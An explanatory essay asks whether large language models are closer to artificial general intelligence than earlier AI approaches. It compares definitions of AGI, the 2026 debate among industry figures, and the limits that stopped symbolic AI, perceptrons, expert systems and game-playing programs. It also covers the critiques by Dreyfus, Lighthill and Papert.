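# Is current AI progress closer to artificial general intelligence than earlier approaches, and how can that be judged in advance?

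## What would it mean for an approach to be closer to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across roughly the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s through several approaches, or families of methods that share a basic idea of how to produce intelligence. Symbolic AI, the leading approach of the early decades, relied on rules and facts that programmers wrote by hand. Deep learning, which became dominant in the 2010s, relies on large networks of simple numerical units whose behaviour is learned from data. Most people who now say that AGI is near have in mind large language models (LLMs), the kind of deep learning behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

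In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the AI systems of the day were "nowhere near" AGI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Models improved between January and September, but much of the difference between the two statements comes from people using "AGI" and "near" to mean different things.

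### How a large language model works

An LLM is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine these probabilities. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Training aims to reduce the average penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "Paris"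 a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01 (using natural logarithms). Facts, grammar and some ability to calculate all help in predicting text, so training builds up something of each in the parameters, even though nobody explains to the model what a capital is. Researchers still disagree about how much of this counts as understanding.

To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. At this stage it only continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, these are scored, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human preferences, usually through another network that predicts which of two answers people would like better, or from an automatic check,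 such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Automatic checks work well for training a model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divides the history of LLMs into four periods. The most recent began in September 2024, and in it models spend extra computation on such chains.

The resulting model still only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, acts on that text. When the model writes a request in an agreed format (run this code, search for this phrase, click here), the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. By repeating this a few hundred times, the model and harness can work through a long job on their own, which is what people mean by an AI agent.

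The harness also controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% with one that discarded it. Claims about what an LLM can do therefore nearly always describe the LLM in a particular harness.

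A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed once training ends. What it learns during a conversation exists only in the text it is processing, and is lost with that text unless the software running it saves notes. The standard design lacks continual learning, which is the ability to learn lastingly from experience during use, as people do all day.

### What counts as AGI

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It requires both breadth and the ability to work without someone directing each step. The definition ties AGI to consequences that people care about, but it doesn't specify whether "most" is counted by jobs, hours or wages. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* mentions a cruder version from leaked internal documents, which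 defines AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass that test with a superb narrow product, or fail it with a general one if competition pushed its price down to cost. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in 2026 cover the economy and the distribution of power more than the charter did, and AGI less.

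A psychometric definition starts from the tests that psychologists give to people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of statistical work on test scores. It yields ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

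- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving stored knowledge accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Physical skills and specialised professional know-how are deliberately excluded from the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

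Weighting the ten areas equally is a choice, and it means that a system that could retain nothing new from one day to the next could still reach 90%. The scores in the ten areas are therefore more informative than the total. "General" also has an older meaning in psychometrics, based on the correlation between abilities: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one underlying score accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks. For four models from September 2024 onwards, the figure was 64%. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges, but the drop is what one would expect if the newer training methods raised some abilities much more than others.

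Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew and how much experience it needed, over a range of tasks that differ from those it has met. He argues against measuring skill itself, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and could use the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show that it can learn anything else, and may instead reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting the moves a system needs to solve a new environment on first contact. A system beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do, on average, across environments that its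 developers have never seen.

An agent can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A bright ten-year-old learns new games quickly but would outperform almost nobody at paid work. A system trained exhaustively in every existing occupation might do most of the world's work and still be useless at a new occupation.

GPT-6 Astra is a real but messier case. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. In that setting, it met a bar that the benchmark's designers had derived from the learning-based definition. But Business Standard also reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step office workflows. That score is weak evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra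 as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Passing ARC-AGI-3 also does not fully satisfy Chollet's definition. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisation that runs the test does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out the open-endedness of the real world.

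Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made a more systematic comparison of this kind. He tested whether five families of definitions supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Psychometric and learning-based definitions did not, and the result for economic definitions was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve caution. The disagreement between definitions is much harder to dispute, since they measure different things.

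In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use median human level on most cognitive tasks as their working definition of AGI, which is perhaps the closest to ordinary usage. They judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

### Three senses of "closer"

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, the claim that LLMs are closer to it than earlier approaches would be ambiguous. It could mean that today's systems do more of what an AGI would do, that less work remains along the LLM route, or that less time remains until somebody builds AGI by any route.

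Suppose a walker with no map wants to reach a town across a river. She follows a road that ends at the bank, where there is no bridge. She is now 300 metres from the town, closer than she has ever been. But measured by the work left along this road, she has made no progress, because walking further in the same direction won't get her across. From the bank, though, she can see a bridge five kilometres upstream that she couldn't see from home, so she will probably arrive sooner than if she had never set out. The road was a stepping stone because it made a route to the town easier to find, even though it couldn't reach the town itself. If fog had hidden the bridge, the same road would have been a dead end and she would only have lost time.

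In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, the total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but none of those points came from storing new long-term memories. Here too, capability clearly rose, but the remaining work may not have shrunk in proportion. Much of the work is done if more engineering of the present kind can supply lasting memory, but if that needs a different kind of network, the 30-point gain may be very little evidence of how far the current approach can go.

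Even then, the time left might be shorter, because LLMs help researchers write code and have attracted heavy investment to the field. It might also be longer. Kahn reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, complained at Davos that everybody in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench". If that shared approach fails, the people working on it will not have been looking for alternatives. The time left also depends on factors outside the technology. If a government halted all large training runs tomorrow, AGI would be further off, even though existing systems could do just as much as before.

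Each sense of "closer" requires different evidence. Tests can show what systems do, once people agree on what to test. Estimating the work left requires some knowledge of the route to AGI, and estimating the time left requires that knowledge plus a forecast of money, talent and politics. In public debate, people often predict a date from test results without discussing the route.

### Four answers about language models

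The boldest answer is that LLMs already are AGI. Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, defended this view in a Comment in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Johnson's account for the university, they set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, together with competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that the leading models meet the lower two tiers and that it would be unreasonable to require the third, since hardly any human meets it.

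Others expect that scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters, data or computation without changing the basic method, will be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is close to this view. According to Kahn, he told an audience at Davos that models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. That forecast leaves almost no time for a new basic method to appear and mature, although it is not an outright claim that scaling is enough.

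A more cautious view is that LLMs are necessary for AGI, or at least help in reaching it, but that something important is still missing. This is the view closest to Hassabis's. He gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, but not through models built exactly like today's, and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed include learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and stronger reasoning and planning. He leads the development of Google's LLMs, so he evidently thinks they are worth building, but his remarks do not make clear whether he expects them to be part of the final system or to help researchers find it.

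Hassabis and the San Diego group disagree partly over the definition of AGI. Hassabis defines it as a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which is roughly the tier that Chen and his colleagues don't require. This is also a much higher bar than the median human level that Genewein and colleagues use within Hassabis's own company. The missing capacity for continual learning doesn't depend on that higher bar, because ordinary people have it.

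LeCun holds that LLMs are a dead end. He said at Davos that no amount of training LLMs, or of training on text alone, will produce human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to one's own actions. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build such models from video. Strictly, though, LLMs are a dead end only if they also contribute little to whatever approach does succeed. A person could accept everything LeCun said about the limits of LLMs and still expect them to speed up the search for their replacement.

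## What did earlier approaches to AI achieve, and what stopped them?

Researchers have called approaches to AI dead ends before, sometimes correctly. Four earlier approaches are worth comparing with language models because each had an early success that led capable people to expect much more. Each ran into a fairly specific obstacle, and often somebody had described it in advance.

### Symbolic problem solving

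In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied how students solved logic problems. The students relied on rules of thumb, or heuristics, which often helped but sometimes failed. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, Newell and Simon built similar rules into a program, the Logic Theorist. It treated logical formulas as arrangements of symbols and searched for a chain of permitted steps leading to a theorem, using heuristics to choose which steps to try. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reports in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

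Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the method of solving problems from the subject of logic. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't take the action yet, making the action possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to ask for one.

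GPS could also undo a step that failed and try another. In one run that Dreyfus reproduces, it had to turn a formula containing the letters P, Q and R into one containing only P and Q. It tried keeping just the first half of the formula, but that half lacked Q. It went back and tried the second half, which lacked P, and then moved on to other rules. It used the same method to solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries.

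Simon and Newell (1958) made ambitious predictions based on this work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a talk Simon gave in November 1957. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also expected that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

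Ten years later the chess and mathematics forecasts were far from coming true. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. A geometry program found a proof of an elementary fact about isosceles triangles. One admirer called the proof new, but Dreyfus traces it back to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1967 Newell and his colleague George Ernst retired the GPS program. It filled the computer's memory on all but modest problems, and they wrote that conceptual difficulties would remain even with more memory.

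The main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. The river puzzle has only 32 arrangements of people and boat, even counting the forbidden ones. But if a problem offers ten possible steps at each point, there are 100,000 ways to take five steps and 10²⁰ ways to take twenty. A computer that checked a million sequences every second would need about three million years to check every twenty-step sequence, and a computer ten times as fast could check sequences only one step longer in the same time. Heuristics help by discarding most of the possibilities, but a heuristic good enough for a small puzzle may discard far too few in a large one.

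Simon and Newell had partly acknowledged the gap between their examples and the wider world. According to Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), their address admitted that computing and operations research had so far concentrated on well-structured problems. Puzzles and formal logic are problems of this kind, because the goal and the permitted steps are specified from the start. Even in formal logic, the Logic Theorist's score was weak evidence that heuristics were the key to thinking, because the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics.

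The best-remembered warning came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view of the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he identified failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. He found that programs worked well only when their designers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. The report led to an almost decade-long collapse of confidence in AI among British academics and funders.

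John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the whole purpose of heuristics was to reduce it. Marvin Minsky had indeed warned in 1961 that simple trial and error would become impractical as the search grew, six years before Newell and Ernst retired GPS and more than a decade before Lighthill's report. But McCarthy also conceded that the belief that GPS could handle any kind of problem solving had led to published predictions, and that its inventors "were mistaken". They had not foreseen how soon the combinatorial explosion would stop their program, even though they knew about it.

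Lighthill's own predictions had mixed results. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and none had appeared by then. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were reading handwritten amounts on cheques with neural networks from a group that included Yann LeCun.

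### The perceptron

Those networks descend from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s. Rosenblatt thought it was easier to build a system that could learn a behaviour than to write the behaviour down as rules. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training uses examples with known answers and, after each mistake, moves the weights in the direction that would have made the correct answer more likely. If any set of weights gets all the examples right, this procedure eventually finds one.

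In a 1958 demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned in about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The physical machine, the Mark I Perceptron, had a grid of 400 light sensors. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the *New York Times* announced it as an electronic brain that teaches itself. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* quotes Rosenblatt himself describing the perceptron in 1959 as the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

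The perceptron's basic limitation shows up in a task with only two inputs. Exclusive-or means answering yes when exactly one of the inputs is on. Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the threshold θ. The perceptron answers yes exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ. Each possible pair of inputs then imposes one condition:

- Inputs 0 and 0, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
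- Inputs 1 and 0, answer yes: *w*₁ > θ
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer yes: *w*₂ > θ
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights and threshold satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved related results about a broader class of machines. These machines apply weights to small detectors, each of which may take input from several points of a picture. One of the theorems shows that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a small region.

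Their proof uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, so each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so if both ends change, the two increases add up and the total is higher still. But the figure with both ends changed is in two pieces again, and the machine wrongly classifies it as connected. The correct answers follow the pattern of exclusive-or, yes for either change alone but no for both or neither, which a weighted sum can't represent.

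A second layer removes the difficulty with exclusive-or. If an added unit *h* gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can answer yes when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* exceeds 0.5. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is yes only when exactly one input is 1. These weights are easy to choose by hand, but perceptrons were attractive because they learned their own. According to the university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers. Rosenblatt had begun to work on the problem with a learning procedure that passed errors backwards through the layers, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the mathematical part of *Perceptrons* ignored it.

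Minsky and Papert briefly discussed many-layered machines at the end of *Perceptrons*. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Their theorems supported their verdict on single-layer machines but not this judgment, and many readers ignored the difference. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that by 1970 only a few poorly funded researchers were still working on neural networks, and Rosenblatt had trouble getting his work published. Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy in the journal *Social Studies of Science*, argues that the belief that researchers had to abandon neural networks owed much to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI.

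In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*, the book he wrote with Minsky, partly because they thought neural networks were wasting research money. But he also said that more than half of the book described surprising things perceptrons could do, and that readers had wrongly taken it as proof that all neural networks were useless.

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, when researchers showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The procedure works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Papert describes a network that learned exclusive-or with backpropagation after 2,232 training cycles. He wondered whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or by how slowly it learned, and he still thought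 talk of powerful new network mechanisms was seriously exaggerated.

Today's deep networks, including LLMs, are many-layered descendants of the perceptron, and developers still train them with backpropagation. The single-layer perceptron was therefore a dead end, as critics had said, but the wider family of networks it led to was not. Neither the theorems of 1969 nor the slow learning of the 1980s showed what the same kind of network would do with many more layers and vastly more computation and data.

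### Expert systems and hand-built knowledge

Symbolic AI recovered by giving up some of its generality. Lighthill had praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from measurements of their fragments, and attributed its success to the detailed chemistry its designers had built in. He expected such specialised programs to keep advancing while general ones disappointed. In the following decade, builders of expert systems applied this idea by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as hundreds of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A general program, the inference engine, then chained the rules to reach a conclusion about a particular case.

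Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules said, roughly, that if an organism is rod-shaped, stains a certain way and grows without oxygen, it is probably a *Bacteroides*. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five medical faculty members.

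XCON was a commercial success. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to work out which components a customer's computer order needed. By 1986 the program had processed around 80,000 orders, and estimates of the savings range from about $25 million to $40 million a year.

These results helped bring government money back into the field. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and British research funders met the same year and set out a plan for "intelligent knowledge-based systems" that became part of a large national programme. Many researchers concluded that a program's intelligence depended more on its knowledge than on clever search.

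Douglas Lenat took this idea furthest. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter by hand the common-sense knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everybody already has it, such as the fact that people stay dead after they die. He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

These systems were limited because human experts had to supply every piece of knowledge and keep it consistent with the rest. XCON grew from several hundred rules to several thousand, and Digital's engineers had to keep rewriting them as the company's products changed. Expert systems also couldn't handle situations their rules didn't cover. In 1984 McCarthy pointed out that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might already have died from loss of fluids,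 which MYCIN had no rules about. Cyc was meant to fill such gaps, and after more than three decades it contained over 20 million rules and facts. It found some commercial uses but never became able to take over its own learning.

Several people had anticipated this difficulty. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create DENDRAL and was a leading promoter of expert systems, was already calling knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck in the 1970s. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers expected little progress on machines that acquire knowledge for themselves until programs had better ways of representing it. Lighthill had been more pessimistic after studying SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. A large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about the blocks, and he warned that a much wider range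 of subjects might be out of practical reach.

### Game-playing systems

Chess attracted AI researchers because it has exact rules and clear winners, and because people who play it well seem intelligent. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that building a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual activity. The standard method was to search through possible moves and replies as far ahead as time allowed, then use a formula called an evaluation function to estimate how good the resulting positions were. Lighthill observed that the formula came entirely from human skill and experience, and that the computer contributed mostly speed.

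In the early 1970s the best chess programs played like good club players. McCarthy thought that to reach master level they would have to recognise patterns corresponding to chess ideas and break a position into smaller problems, as people do, as well as search better. He had also bet £250 that programs would play better than amateurs by 1978, and he lost.

McCarthy was also wrong about what chess required. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and used an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It had little of what McCarthy had expected to be necessary. Simon and Newell's forecast came true thirty years late, and the winning machine could only play chess. The combinatorial explosion remained, but in chess a machine could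 manage it with enough speed and careful selection.

That approach failed in Go, which offers roughly 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go either, so DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind trained a deep network to suggest promising moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning. A search program used the suggestions to decide which lines to explore and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

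Hassabis, who led DeepMind, hoped that such general-purpose methods could help with problems such as climate modelling and disease. They transferred well to other board games but were hard to apply directly to most real work. AlphaGo could play millions of practice games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and it could learn from them because every game has an undisputed result. A manager trying to improve a hospital has neither an exact simulator nor a clear final score. This limitation was foreseeable, since researchers had chosen games partly to avoid such complications. Lighthill had noted in 1972 that researchers confined their robots to worlds like a chessboard or a table of blocks.

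### How language models differ

The approaches compare as follows. The last column lists what people had to supply before the system could take on a new task.

| Approach | What it could do | What it could not do | Work needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic problem solving | Prove short theorems and solve well-defined puzzles | Cope with the growth of possibilities in larger problems | A symbolic description of the problem, its permitted steps and useful heuristics |
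| Single-layer perceptron | Learn to sort simple patterns | Compute exclusive-or from its raw inputs | Suitable detectors and labelled examples |
| Expert systems | Match specialists in a narrow field | Handle cases that their rules did not cover | Hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules |
| Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | Do anything except play chess | In effect, a new machine |
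| AlphaGo and its successors | Learn board games to superhuman level | Learn without a simulator and a clear score | The rules of the game and a new training run |
| LLMs | Translate, write code and answer questions with one set of parameters | Learn lastingly from use in their standard design, or reliably complete long office workflows | Often just a written request, sometimes tools or further training |

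LLMs differ from earlier systems most obviously in breadth. MYCIN could recommend treatment for meningitis and XCON could configure a computer, but neither could do the other's task. A single LLM can make a reasonable attempt at both, and at tasks where earlier approaches failed completely. Five US government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in roughly a decade, according to Dreyfus, before an official review in 1966 found no foreseeable prospect of useful results. LLMs translate between many languages although nobody wrote translation rules for them. Earlier researchers also wanted this generality, and GPS was designed to have it, but GPS could work on a new problem only after somebody had expressed the problem as symbols and permitted steps.

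LLMs also differ from Cyc in how little people have to write for each task. Cyc's builders had to decide which facts mattered and express them in a formal language, and each new subject required more expert labour. An LLM learns much of the same knowledge from text that people had already written for other purposes, and its training can cover thousands of subjects at once. This removes much of the bottleneck that Feigenbaum described, at least for knowledge that people have written down.

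A modern Lighthill could object that the intelligence in LLMs still comes from the people who wrote their training text. This is partly true, and developers also do a lot of work by hand, from choosing the training data to building the harness. But most of this labour serves many tasks at once, so the objection is weaker against LLMs than it was against chess programs with hand-written evaluation functions. AlphaGo's limitation applies more directly, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks also needs a clear result to score, and much of people's work has none.

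## Does early success show that an approach is on the right path?

With each earlier approach to AI, some capable people took an early success as proof that the same path would lead to the final goal. Critics call this the first-step fallacy. Few people would defend the inference when it is stated plainly, but it is harder to say how much evidence an early success does provide.

### From translation to the tree

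The idea came out of machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first full-time researchers in the field and later one of its sternest critics. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 1960 survey in which Bar-Hillel looked back at the field's early optimism. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close, but those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. For example, a program could look up each word in a dictionary, but it couldn't tell what "pen" means in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so this pen must be a playpen.

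Bar-Hillel later made the point more generally in a talk to AI researchers, which Dreyfus quotes in his 1972 book. Bar-Hillel said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that only technical work remains. In his view, getting from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than getting from a poor performance to a good one.

Bar-Hillel complained that researchers misjudged how much work was left, but Dreyfus doubted that they were heading towards the goal at all. In 1965 he objected to defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", a definition he had found in an anthology of AI papers. He wrote that it would let the first man to climb a tree claim tangible progress towards flight to the Moon. He later credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with a version in which a monkey climbs the tree. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*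 (Mitchell, 2021) quotes that version.

Dreyfus contrasted climbing a tree to reach the moon with accelerating towards the speed of light. Acceleration gets harder and harder, although each gain is more of the same thing. The climber progresses easily until he reaches the top of the tree, where he can climb no further. He could not have predicted this from his steady progress up to that point.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. As examples, she cites descriptions of Deep Blue, Watson (IBM's question-answering system) and GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model) as first steps or steps towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle people keep failing to expect.

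The reasoning that these critics reject goes roughly like this:

1. An approach has produced a system that does a small part of what human intelligence does.
2. Intelligent abilities lie on a continuum, so more improvement of the same kind leads from the small part to the whole.
3. Therefore the approach is on the path to AGI, and enough further work along it will get there.

An early success supports only the first premise. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the anthology, defended the continuum by pointing out that nobody had shown an insurmountable hurdle along it. Dreyfus answered by rewriting their passage for a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could say just as truly that nobody had proved the philosopher's stone impossible. Alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and they were right to be impressed. But no amount of improvement in their methods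 would have turned lead into gold, because that requires changing the atom's nucleus. They knew of no insurmountable hurdle mainly because they didn't know enough chemistry to recognise one.

### A weak claim and a strong one

An early success therefore does not guarantee that an approach can take the last step. This claim is weak and plainly correct, but Dreyfus went on to make a much stronger one. In his 1972 book, he wrote that nobody can claim even an easy first step without a reason to believe that further steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and that the programs of the day might be strides in the opposite direction. By 2012 he was arguing that there was no reason to think AI was making progress towards its goal, or that the goal was possible.

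Projects that later succeeded are a problem for the strong claim, because their first steps also guaranteed nothing. In March 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket from a farm in Massachusetts. It rose 41 feet (about 12 metres), which is lower than the top of a tall tree. A critic could have said that Goddard was no closer to reaching the Moon than a monkey climbing a tree, but liquid-fuelled rockets took people there 43 years later. A reader made a similar point in reply to the forum post *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, which uses Mount Everest instead of a tree, by asking about getting to space by scaling up bottle rockets.

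Dreyfus could have answered that Goddard had the reason he was asking for. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for calculating how much speed a rocket gains, given the speed of its exhaust and the proportion of its mass that is fuel. Nothing in the equation implied that rockets could climb no higher than a tree. This is a good answer, but it means that the remark about the Moon doesn't settle anything by itself. People need to know something about how trees and rockets gain height to tell one from the other, and in the 1960s neither Dreyfus nor his opponents had the equivalent of Tsiolkovsky's equation for intelligence.

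The strong claim also leaves out stepping stones. Another reader of the forum post warned against the opposite mistake of working ineffectually on the real problem when work on neighbouring problems would show what it requires. Alchemy itself was a stepping stone. The alchemists never made gold, but they left later chemists furnaces, stills and a practical knowledge of many substances.

### The replies to Dreyfus

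Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacked Dreyfus's evidence that the field had stagnated. He complained that Dreyfus took most of his examples from an anthology of the field's earliest papers, and argued that the programs they described had probably performed badly because they were full of bugs. He also arranged for Dreyfus to play against a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and the program won.

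Papert used the game to set Dreyfus a dilemma about whether Greenblatt's program, which played respectable tournament chess, was a significant development. If it wasn't, because it was not the world champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would become superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If it was, then Dreyfus had already misjudged how far digital computers could go, and he had no reliable way to tell where the limit was.

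Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantities. Even if the programs had failed because the tasks were beyond the computers of the time, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He thought Dreyfus had seen a few small, cheap experiments run into difficulty and mistaken this for a limit on all possible machines.

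Stager and Martinez recall in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* that Papert called this error the unthinkable fallacy. It means declaring a procedure impossible merely because you can't think how to carry it out. Although Papert knew a great deal about programming, he came close to committing the fallacy himself a year later, when he and Minsky judged in *Perceptrons*, without proof, that many-layered machines would be sterile.

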